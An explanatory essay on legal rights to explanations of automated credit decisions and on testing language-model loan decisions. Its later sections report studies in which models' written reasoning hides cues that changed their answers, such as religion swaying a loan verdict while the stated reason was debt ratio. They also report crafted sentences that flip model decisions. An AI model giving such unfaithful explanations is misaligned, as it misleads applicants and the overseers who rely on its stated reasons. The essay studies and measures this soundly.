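### SCHUFA and the decision shared by two companies

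German courts have since had to work out what such an explanation contains. Their cases concern SCHUFA, a credit bureau that sends banks and shops an estimate of how likely a person is to meet their obligations. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that the decision was the bank's. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether the person gets a contract. But customers could not prove that the score had this effect, because they could not see how the bank made its decision.

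The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, made this easier on 21 October 2026. If SCHUFA supplies a score and a refusal soon follows, courts are to presume that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". The presumption replaces the counterfactual test of whether the bank would have accepted the same person with a better score, which the customer has no way to run.

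*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports the court's full reasons in the four cases. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six regional appeal courts that had asked consumers for too much proof.

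Even so, SCHUFA won all four appeals. The cases return to the appeal court in Dresden, which has to check whether each score was decisive, and the claimants have to rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

An explanation of ratings and weights is closer to a feature attribution than to a counterfactual, and it may not answer the claimant's question. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man whose estimated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% in inquiries from the same bank within a year. SCHUFA's letter included risk ratings for each type of data but did not explain the variation. The unexplained variation raises the Harvard group's question of why similar cases get different results.

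If the man's data changed between inquiries, changing the entries back one at a time would show which ones mattered. But SCHUFA calculates different scores for different purposes, so the bank may have asked for more than one kind of score. In that case the difference between the scores would come from the model, and no change to his data would account for it.

Hubrig objects that people can get the detailed explanation only after a score has harmed them. She says the judgment turns a right to question these systems in advance into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The Harvard group's conditions for requiring an explanation would tend to support the German court, since they include an effect on another person and a reason to suspect a mistake. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for every automated decision and would presumably side with Hubrig. Her position seems stronger for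 errors in a file, because someone who learns about an error before applying can correct it, while after a refusal they may already have lost the flat.

### Newer rights in the AI Act and in California

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An affected person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act takes effect in stages, and this right depends on the Act's rules about which systems are high-risk.

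Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for someone refused a loan by a fully automated system. It could matter more when an employee makes the final decision after seeing a score, because the data protection rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. Article 86's phrase "main elements of the decision" seems to mean the main factors, and the article does not mention what would have happened if the facts had been different.

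California's privacy regulator has issued rules that businesses must follow from January 2027 if they use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions. A consumer can ask how the technology processed their data to produce its output and how the business used that output. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law, so these rules may matter more for jobs and housing than for loans.

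### The argument that the two properties are enough

Doshi-Velez and Kortz did not simply list two desirable properties. They argued that AI systems can generally supply the explanations the law requires, and the argument runs as follows:

- When the law requires an explanation, it typically seeks to establish whether and how certain factors affected the outcome.
- Local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness capture this in technical terms.
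- A system whose explanations have both properties therefore supplies what the law requires.

The rules above fit the opening premise fairly well. The European court's concern with which data a company used, and how, is almost the same idea. Regulation B fits imperfectly because a lender has to identify the principal factors but doesn't have to explain how they affected the outcome. An explanation with both properties would tell the applicant more about those effects than Regulation B requires.

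An explanation with both properties might give less than the law requires. A statement about one factor can be local and counterfactually faithful even if it leaves out a second factor that mattered as much. Regulation B prohibits such omissions if the second factor was a principal reason for the decision.

### Causes and justifications

The main objection to the opening premise is that the law often requires good reasons for a decision, and a cause may be a bad reason. Doshi-Velez and Kortz mention a surgeon who puts off an important operation because of the phase of the moon. "The moon is in the wrong phase" might be a perfect local explanation, and it might also be counterfactually faithful if the surgeon would have operated a week later, but it is not an acceptable reason for the delay.

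Several of the group's own legal examples involve justification. A government agency that adopts a new policy must explain the change publicly, and if someone challenges one of its decisions in court, it must show that the decision was not arbitrary. In most discrimination cases, once the person complaining has produced some evidence of intentional bias, the other side has to offer an innocent explanation, and it would lose if it truthfully said that prejudice caused the decision.

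The group can reply that explaining a decision and judging it are separate steps. The explanation shows which factors mattered, and a court then decides whether the law permitted their use. This reply works well where the law forbids a factor outright, because showing that the factor affected the decision then largely settles the legal question.

It works less well where a factor is lawful only if the lender has good grounds for using it. Suppose the refused applicant learns that recent inquiries added 2.5 points, and objects that they were comparing mortgage offers, which has nothing to do with failing to repay. To settle the point, someone would need repayment records for many people with recent inquiries. Rerunning the model on altered copies of this applicant's file shows only that it counts inquiries, which nobody disputes.

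Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, allows some automated decisions based on scores and includes lists of criteria that affect whether scoring is lawful. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision by Germany's data protection authorities, sets out how those lists also matter for other scoring. Under the decision, companies that rely on their legitimate interests should consider the reasoning behind the lists when they weigh those interests against other people's. Companies that rely on a contract or a legal duty must consider the lists when they judge whether the processing is necessary. A faithful explanation could reveal that a score used one of the listed criteria, but it could not show that the use was necessary.

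The European court wants people to be able to "understand and challenge" a decision. The two properties provide most of what someone needs to challenge the facts. To challenge the relevance of a factor, they also need evidence of how well it predicts repayment, which the lender usually holds.

### Facts that changing the inputs cannot reveal

Even when a legal question concerns causes, the relevant cause may lie outside the decision system. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes an example that the April 2026 rule has made more important. Regulation B still prohibits lenders from using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic if they designed or applied it intending to treat people differently. Since 21 July 2026, it has no longer recognised claims based only on a neutral practice's disproportionate effect on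 a protected group.

In the earlier example, many women in the invented lender's area have short credit histories. Two lenders could use the same formula, which counts a short history against applicants, one because a short history predicts default and the other to turn women away. Both would refuse the same people and could truthfully send them the same explanations, but only the second would be acting unlawfully under the new rule. An investigator would have to look for evidence of the motive in emails, design documents or employees' testimony.

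The SCHUFA presumption deals with another cause outside the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would not show the customer whether the bank relied on it. Testing the whole decision would require rerunning the bank's procedure as well as the bureau's, and a person may carry out part of the bank's procedure.

The two properties therefore capture how a given model responds to a given file, which is a large part of what someone refused credit wants to know. They do not capture why a company chose the model or what it did with the output.

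### Choosing among true explanations

The conclusion that an explanation with both properties is enough also assumes that whoever chooses the explanation is trying to inform the recipient. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg, who argue that ambiguity in explanations lets companies choose ones that are hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues are concerned with situations where the company and the recipient have opposing interests, as when a refused applicant may be looking for grounds to complain and the lender would prefer that they not find any.

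Everyone the invented lender refuses would have got the loan with low utilisation. The lender could therefore send them all the same true statement: "With low utilisation, you would have got the loan."

Each of these letters would be local and counterfactually faithful, and the lender would pass a test of such statements on every refusal. No letter would mention credit history, even though the lender never refuses anyone with a long one. If short histories are more common among women, the lender has a motive to leave credit history out of its letters.

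The legal rules offer some protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires that people can understand which of their data a company used, and a customer told only about utilisation can't understand that. Under Regulation B, the lender would break the rules by leaving out a short history if it was a principal reason. But the lender chooses how to decide which reasons are principal, and the earlier comparisons showed several methods it could use.

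Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations a company generates after the decision are unsuitable for the law's purposes in such conflicts. This seems right when the company freely chooses the explanation, but less clearly right when the recipient or a regulator chooses the question. In the Harvard group's test for bias in a loan decision, the investigator chooses which characteristic to change, and the lender can't substitute a question about income. An applicant who could ask "What if my credit history had been long?" would get the answer the standard letter leaves out.

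The applicant would first need a list of the factors the lender uses, because they can't ask about a factor they don't know exists. The lender could then run every single change and every pair of changes, which takes only 465 runs for a model with 30 yes-or-no factors. Factors with many possible values would need more runs. A regulator could also reduce the lender's freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance.

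Someone still has to check that the lender answers with the model it actually used. Doshi-Velez and Kortz noted that a system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, but that verifying that it does so may require some transparency. The European procedure for trade secrets could help, because it lets an authority or court examine material that the applicant never sees.

### The comparison with people

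A defender of the 2017 argument can reply that human decision-makers also pick reasons that suit them. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant can cite credit utilisation as easily as a program can. If the law accepts the officer's account, it seems unfair to demand more of software.

People can also give wrong reasons without meaning to. Doshi-Velez and Kortz cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of its studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that position could have affected them. Their explanations may have sounded sensible, but they were not counterfactually faithful, because rearranging the stockings would have changed which pair they chose.

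The Harvard group thought that programs have some advantages over people in explaining decisions. They can repeat a decision exactly, and they don't feel social pressure. The law protects juries from having to explain their verdicts partly because public accountability might push them towards popular but legally wrong ones, and the group saw no need to give programs that protection. The program is free of social pressure, but the company that designs the explanation system and approves the wording of its letters has commercial reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

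People have an advantage when nobody expected a decision to need explaining. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, after a patient sues, but a program may have deleted the data by then, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy or storage costs. A person can also answer follow-up questions about a factor nobody thought to record, while the kind of program the group had in mind would need more training data to do so.

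The group therefore separated considerations that depend on who makes the decision from those that do not. The importance of the decision and the usefulness of an explanation are the same whether a person or a program refuses a loan, but the reliability of the explanation and the cost of producing it differ. Because of these differences, the group expected that the law might eventually require more of programs in some situations and more of people in others.

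In European law, the right to information about the logic of a decision already covers only automated decisions, so a loan officer who assesses an application by hand does not owe the customer the same explanation. Article 86 and the Californian rules also apply only when technology is involved. Regulation B is closer to the Harvard group's position, because its duty to give principal reasons is the same for people and programs.

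There are reasons to treat automated systems and human decision-makers differently. One scoring system can decide millions of applications, so a misleading choice of reasons affects far more people than one officer's excuses do. It is also easier to demand a more accurate explanation from a system that can rerun its decisions. Although the comparison with people shows that it would be odd to insist on perfect explanations, it doesn't show that local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness are enough, because courts that doubt a person's reasons can question that person, call colleagues and read the file.

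### Other ways to hold a system to account

Doshi-Velez and Kortz compared explanation with theoretical guarantees and statistical evidence. They thought each suited a different kind of problem, so they did not expect explanation alone to address all of them.

A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system follows certain rules. It is the best option where people can state both the problem and the solution precisely, which is rare. A lottery is fair because it follows the right process, even though nobody can fully explain why a particular number came up. Lending as a whole is too loosely defined for a proof of fairness, but a lender can guarantee narrower properties. For example, anyone with the invented lender's formula can prove that removing a problem from a file never raises the risk score.

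Statistical evidence works where people agree on how to measure success and can accept waiting for some failures to occur. An automatic landing system for aircraft could be justified by having fewer accidents than human pilots, without an explanation of any particular landing. In lending, repayment records could settle the dispute over whether recent inquiries predict default, which an explanation of one refusal can't. Statistics can also reveal a pattern that a lender's choice of reasons conceals. If the invented lender sent everyone the same letter about utilisation, its approval rates by length of credit history would quickly show that history length mattered.

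The group recommended explanation where people can't fully specify the goals in advance and the inputs may be wrong. Credit files contain mistakes, so lending qualifies. But explanations take engineering work, and they can also lead to worse decisions, because an employee who has to defend a decision may reject the system's best answer for one that is easier to justify. The group also accepted that experience can reduce the need for explanations, as in medicine, where newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues and experienced doctors usually don't. By that reasoning, a regulator might require more explanation for decisions by a newly trained credit model than by one with a long record, and return to the stricter requirement when the lender retrains the model.

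The balance between these tools also depends on what the law allows people to do with them. After the April 2026 rule, statistics showing that a neutral credit policy excludes more women are no longer enough to establish a violation of Regulation B. Cooley notes that state fair lending laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on a policy's effects. Where they don't, a woman who suspects that a lender deliberately uses credit history as a proxy for sex needs evidence of the lender's intent, but she may have only a letter that reads "length of credit history".

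## How decisions by language models differ

The invented lender's formula takes four yes-or-no factors. A lender could instead give a language model the whole application file, including the applicant's letter about a missed payment, and ask it whether to grant the loan.

The model splits the file into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that might come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If it gives "refuse" a probability of 70% and "approve" 30% when it answers, it will refuse this applicant in about seven runs out of ten. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning also differs between runs, and the probability of refusal depends on that reasoning. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely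 token.

Decision models are a newer kind of language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the first, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. OpenAI made its own version generally available a month later, according to *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026).

Doshi-Velez and Kortz based their case for explanation on several assumptions about AI systems. Language models break some of them and improve on one.

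### The same file twice

Commercial language models are usually not reproducible, although the working group assumed that anyone could change a system's inputs and rerun it "in a reproducible and robust manner". Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven models through two services each. Each of the fourteen deployments received the same 70 requests five times a day for two days. Each request asked whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a certain requirement.

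Twelve of the fourteen changed at least one verdict. Within one day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own service, and GPT-6 Astra on 6 through OpenAI's. On one request, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Verdicts on most requests were much steadier, and two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed 8% of the time on average. Answers to questions of judgment may vary more. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations ten times each, and the typical model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question.

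Suzuki asked for temperature 0, but eight deployments rejected the setting. Even where it is accepted, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

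A lender that runs its own model can prevent this. Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B with software that makes each answer independent of the batch, and all 700 outputs were identical to the last character. With that feature off and eight requests arriving at once, the verdict changed on 5 of the 70 requests. The feature made the run take 18% longer. Suzuki works for the company that built the software, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) also treats exact reproducibility as a solvable engineering problem. The assumption therefore fails for most services bought from outside but holds for a lender willing to run its own model this way. That lender also has to record its hardware and settings, because changing the type of processor changed the outputs.

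Decision models come closer to repeatable decisions without special effort. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five of them made the same choice in 96% to 100% of repeated requests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev five times over a set of grading decisions. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, always in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. Similarly, *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary language models' token probabilities vary between runs mainly when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The variation therefore mostly affects borderline applicants, who are also the most likely to have been approved if one fact had been different.

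### The same facts in other words

Doshi-Velez and Kortz also assumed that the boundary between approval and refusal is relatively simple, so a tiny change to an application should not cause a large, chaotic change in the outcome.

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested four decision models and three ordinary language models by rewriting each request without changing its content, for example by reordering the columns or turning a row of numbers into sentences. Between 32% and 43% of each model's classifications of individual records changed under at least one rewrite of the table. Sending an identical request again changed only 2% to 9% for the models whose weights are public. Accuracy often hardly moved, because the changed decisions were right about as often as before, so a lender that monitors only accuracy could miss the problem. Confident decisions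 changed much less often. Among the quarter of classifications where Jev's confidence was highest, fewer than 1% changed.

A model that answers consistently can still be sensitive to how a request is presented. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, OpenAI's decision model, gave the same answer whenever Zhang and colleagues repeated a request, but listing the possible answers in reverse order changed 23% of its classifications. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that two similar wordings could each give stable but different results. Making a model deterministic therefore removes only one source of arbitrary decisions.

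Adding irrelevant text to a question can also change a model's decision. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) added background sentences to questions that four systems had answered correctly, leaving the right answer unchanged. One neutral sentence switched 2% to 8% of the correct decisions to a particular wrong answer. When a program searched for effective additions, with up to 64 attempts per question, the figure rose to between 61% and 73%. In one example, a sentence about future generations moved Jev from 97% confidence in the right answer to 54% confidence in a wrong one. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of the successful additions to be natural and free of evidence that should have changed the answer.

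These questions mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, and Jev was hardest to mislead on the legal ones, at 40%. For an ordinary applicant who writes one letter, the lower range is probably the better guide. The higher range indicates the risk from anyone who can try many drafts on the same model, such as a loan broker.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tried to find simpler models that behave like Claude Opus 4.6. They gave Claude a table of labelled examples and asked it to classify new ones. When the table had two columns, methods that rely on the nearest examples matched up to 92% of its answers. With more columns, the best of 252 standard models matched only 64.8%. A lender would normally submit one applicant's file at a time, so its model might behave more simply. But the result is a bad sign for any explanation system that summarises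 a language model's behaviour over many factors in a short rule.

### Unlisted factors, late questions and pressure

According to Doshi-Velez and Kortz, explanations are easiest to give when people know the relevant factors in advance. A lender can list the factors in its lending policy, but a language model may respond to anything in an applicant's file.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide loan, job and university applications. A separate language model read 30 of the files for each task and suggested factors that might matter. The researchers then compared the decisions on versions of each file with and without each factor. Two Gemma models approved loans 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. Three models favoured signs of good English by 2 to 5 points. Regulation B requires lenders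 to describe the factors they actually considered, and a lender using one of these models might not know that tone was among them.

The same experiment shows an advantage of language models. In 2017 the group thought that an AI system could not answer questions about a new factor after a decision without more training data. An investigator can now ask a language model to rewrite a stored file with that factor changed, then run the decision system on the result. For example, if a court asks two years later whether the tone of a letter mattered, the investigator can test this without collecting thousands of letters and labelling their tone.

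The file still has to contain some trace of the factor, and the lender still needs the same model. The model's name may not be enough to identify it. Suzuki found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day, but one or two of them were different the next day, under the same name.

The group also believed that AI systems do not feel social pressure. A language model has no job to lose, but its training can teach it to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. A model's loan decision might similarly shift if the file included a note that the branch manager was keen to approve the loan. Even text that puts no pressure on the model can affect its decisions. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that models made more cautious choices after negative background text and less cautious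 ones after positive text.

A lender cannot safely assume that its model is immune to pressure. But any pressure has to reach the model through its input, which the lender can store. A tester can then delete a manager's note from the file and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

### When a factor matters to a decision that varies

Suppose a tester applies the group's test for gender bias to a model that ignores gender and refuses the original file 70% of the time and the altered copy equally often. One run of each will give different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the tester may wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

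Both properties can be restated in terms of probability. Let p(x) be the probability that the model refuses file x, and let x′ be a counterfactual input, a copy with one or more factors changed. Then

effect of the change = p(x) − p(x′)

A factor matters in this case if changing it shifts the probability of refusal. A local explanation lists the factors with the largest effects, and it is counterfactually faithful if the probabilities it implies for the changed files are close to the model's actual probabilities. Suppose low utilisation would reduce this applicant's probability of refusal from 70% to 55%. It would be unfaithful to tell the applicant, "With low utilisation, you would have got the loan", because the model would still refuse more often than not. A faithful explanation would give both probabilities, from which the applicant could also learn that the refusal was partly due to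 chance and that the same file might succeed next time.

A test that looks only at the most likely decision would miss this effect, because the most likely decision is refusal in both versions. *Framing Matters* (2026) therefore measures the shift in probabilities as well as the share of decisions that flip. It adds up the changes in the probability of each answer, which here gives 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, its threshold for a high shift. It also measures how much a neutral paraphrase changes the decision, and a test of a loan factor needs the same comparison. If a neutral paraphrase can move the probability of refusal by 15 points, a 15-point shift after a rewrite is weak evidence that utilisation was responsible.

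Measuring probabilities takes many runs. To tell a refusal rate p₁ from a rate p₂, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 70% and 55%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 runs of each version. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,370.

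At 160 runs per version, checking every change to one or two of 30 yes-or-no factors takes about 75,000 runs, including those of the original file, instead of 465. Even if none of the changes had an effect, about 23 of the 465 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level. The tester would need a stricter threshold, and therefore more runs.

Decision models avoid most of this work because they return the probability directly. Willison gives Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that price, running 466 versions of a 2,000-token file once each would cost about four cents. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, by 0.007 to 0.039 on average, so a tester should repeat any close comparison. If the lender refuses everyone whose probability of default is above a fixed level, the decision rarely varies,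 and the 2017 definitions apply almost unchanged. A language model that answers without first writing out its reasoning also avoids most of this work if its provider discloses the token probabilities.

Another way to save runs is to test many applications instead of repeating one. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of up to 2,500 loan applications once. For each factor, they took the applications where only one version was approved and checked whether one version was approved more often than the other. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file said they belonged to a minority religion. This is good evidence about the model, but it does not explain any individual refusal, because the average could come from a small shift for everyone or a large one for a few borderline applicants. Someone who wants to know whether religion affected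 their own application still needs repeated runs of their own file.

### Changing one thing in a text

Changing only one factor is harder in a written file than on a form, where a tester can change one entry and leave the others alone.

Swapping names or pronouns is the simplest method and leaves the rest of the text intact, but a new name can suggest a different age, class or ethnicity as well as a different gender. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, some edits changed pronouns, others changed "Neil" to "Neila", and others added explicit labels such as "male". The results for a given model depended on which edit they used. Automatic editing also produced some unlikely applicants, including one named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

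Testing a factor such as tone requires rewriting the text, which a language model can do. When it makes a letter more formal, it may also correct the grammar, add a sentence or drop a detail. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check for such side effects, and this check removed 42% of the factors they had planned to test. The checking model's ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so it probably missed some flawed edits. A sensible control is to have the model that made the edits also rewrite the letter without changing its tone.

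Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, also tell the rewriting model which other concepts to hold fixed. They take these from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. To use the graph, the tester must decide whether an edit represents a correction to a person's file or a change in their life, because income should change with a new job but not with a corrected job title.

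The third method is to find a similar real case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. They argue that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between factors, and they found that an existing editing method produced medically inconsistent breast cancer cases. Real cases avoid impossible combinations, but if two features differ, the comparison cannot show which one changed the decision. Mayne and colleagues kept everything else equal by generating the text from tables with a fixed template. Two real loan files would also differ in wording and in unrecorded details.

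### Ranking factors by their effects

Gat and colleagues propose a minimum standard for explanations of this kind, which they call order-faithfulness. The effect of a change is the model's average output if every text had the new value of a concept, minus its average output if every text had the old value. An explanation method gives each change a score S. It is order-faithful if, on average over datasets,

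S(change 1) > S(change 2) exactly when effect(change 1) > effect(change 2)

If the method ranks the delinquency above the tone of the letter, removing the delinquency must really have the larger effect. The sizes of the scores can be wrong as long as their order is right.

Their theorem shows that methods that approximate counterfactual texts are order-faithful whatever process produced the texts. Non-causal methods, which use only observed data, lack this guarantee. For any process that produces texts, there is a slightly different process, and a model, for which the non-causal method gets the order wrong.

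The proof adds a hidden cause. Suppose a lender's records show that people who write formal letters get more loans. The model may reward formality, or it may reward something else that financially careful people tend to mention, and those people may also write formally. The records could look the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the records will give the same ranking in both and must be wrong in one. Running the model on a less formal version of the same letter can distinguish the two.

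The guarantee for counterfactual methods is proved only for altered texts that produce, on average, the same outputs as a real change in the concept would. A rewrite meant to change the tone may not meet this condition if it also corrects the grammar. Order-faithfulness also concerns averages, so a method can meet the standard and still put the factors in the wrong order for a particular applicant. Order-faithfulness is a reasonable minimum for comparing models, but it is a weaker requirement than counterfactual faithfulness.

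Gat and colleagues tested both approaches by estimating the effects of 24 concept changes on five models' predictions. Counterfactuals written by a language model gave strong explanations. Matching each text to similar existing ones also beat many other methods, and was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging over several counterfactuals instead of using one improved every method.

### Attribution over tokens, passages and concepts

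Feature attribution methods such as LIME and Shapley values can score the parts of a text just as they score the entries on a form, but someone first has to decide what counts as a part, such as a token or a paragraph. The table shows how much computation it takes to remove or change each part once in a file of 2,000 tokens and 20 paragraphs, if each changed version is run 160 times.

| Part | Versions, including the original | Runs |
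|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,001 | 320,160 |
| Paragraphs | 21 | 3,360 |
| Ten concepts | 11 | 1,760 |

Explanations at the level of tokens are the most detailed, but they provide the least useful reasons. Deleting "no" from "no missed payments" may change the decision, but a notice that listed "no" as the reason would mean nothing to the applicant. Most other single deletions probably have effects too small to detect in 160 runs. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead calculate gradients for all the tokens at once, which takes far less computation. However, gradients describe only the effects of very small changes to the numbers that represent a word, and applicants can't make such changes.

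Explanations based on whole paragraphs are easier to read. But if the delinquency appears in both the credit report and the applicant's letter, deleting either one may not change the decision, because the other may be enough to produce it. An exact Shapley calculation tests every combination of paragraphs. For 20 paragraphs, that would take 1,048,576 versions of the input, so in practice a tester would have to estimate the values from a sample.

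A lender might save that effort by asking the model to quote the passages it relied on, but these quotations are less stable than the decisions they support. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its decision on 11 of the 70 requests within a day and cited different passages on 23. Quoting a passage also does not show that removing it would have changed the decision.

Concepts come closest to the reasons that the law requires. To check how accurately their method finds them, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour applicants with certain characteristics. The method detected 85% of these hidden preferences and got the direction right every time. It was also fairly consistent across five runs of the loan experiment on another Gemma model, finding a gender effect in all five and an effect of English proficiency in four. Testing a factor can require two versions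 of thousands of applications, although stopping once the answer was clear reduced the work by about a third.

Such a method can only find concepts that a person or another model has proposed testing. A lender can also ask a language model why it refused someone, and the answer may include a factor that nobody else considered. A lender can't do this with a decision model because, as Willison points out, it returns only numbers.

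## How far language models' own explanations predict their decisions

When a lender asks a language model why it refused an application, the answer is a self-explanation, the model's own account of its decision. It has the form of a local explanation because it concerns one applicant and names factors that a person can understand. It usually also implies something about how the model would decide if the applicant's file were different. Suppose the model refuses the invented applicant and writes, "High utilisation was the main problem. I gave little weight to the delinquency." The applicant would expect low utilisation to help a great deal and a clean payment record to help very little. A tester can check both expectations by changing the file and running the model again.

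A well-written explanation is not necessarily faithful, and the quality of the writing is no evidence that it is. The model writes explanations as it writes anything else, by picking likely next tokens, and it may cite high utilisation because that is a common reason for refusing a loan. It might produce the same two sentences if it had reacted to the tone of the applicant's letter. The shoppers who preferred the right-hand stockings also gave sensible reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that asking for one may change the decision itself. A tester should therefore request an explanation for every version of a file or for none.

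Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* points out that an answer can depend on this reasoning even if the reasoning leaves out what drove the decision. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan cases, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The reasoning may well have produced each decision, but it did not cite religion in either case.

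### Planting a cue

The oldest of the common tests adds a cue that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed a model worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned them.

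*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

These percentages cover only the cues that changed an answer. A model that mentions every cue, whether or not it mattered, would score 100%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* instead uses a correlation that also covers cues with no effect. Suppose a tester plants 100 cues and gets these results:

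| | Model mentions the cue | Model does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 15 | 5 |
| Cue had no effect | 60 | 20 |

This model scores 75% on the hint test because it mentions 15 of the 20 cues that mattered. But it also mentions 75% of the cues that did not matter, so the correlation between a cue's being mentioned and its mattering is zero, and readers cannot use the mentions to tell which cues mattered. For two real models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, this correlation was close to zero before the researchers trained them to improve it.

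Hint tests also become less useful as models improve. Mayne and colleagues note that recent models increasingly ignore planted hints, which leaves few changed answers to study. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable tests specifically for whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

Hint tests are also narrow, since each has one known cue and one expected effect, whereas a loan file contains many possible influences. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 points on more general questions. A model's score on hint tests is therefore weak evidence about how it would explain a loan refusal.

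### Comparing stated influence with measured influence

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues avoid planted cues by changing what is already in the question. A language model lists the concepts in a question and the values each could take. The researchers then change one concept at a time to measure its effect on the answers. They score faithfulness as the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence.

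Suppose a lender's model gives these results for similar applicants:

| Factor | Effect on the probability of refusal | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 15 points | 90% |
| Tone of the letter | 10 points | 0% |
| Past delinquency | 2 points | 70% |

The correlation is only 0.08. The explanations are right about utilisation, but they omit the tone of the letter and exaggerate the effect of the delinquency. A hint test that changed the tone might have caught the omission, but it would have missed the exaggeration. Both errors matter to an applicant. The exaggeration, for example, could lead them to spend months disputing a record that has little effect on the decision.

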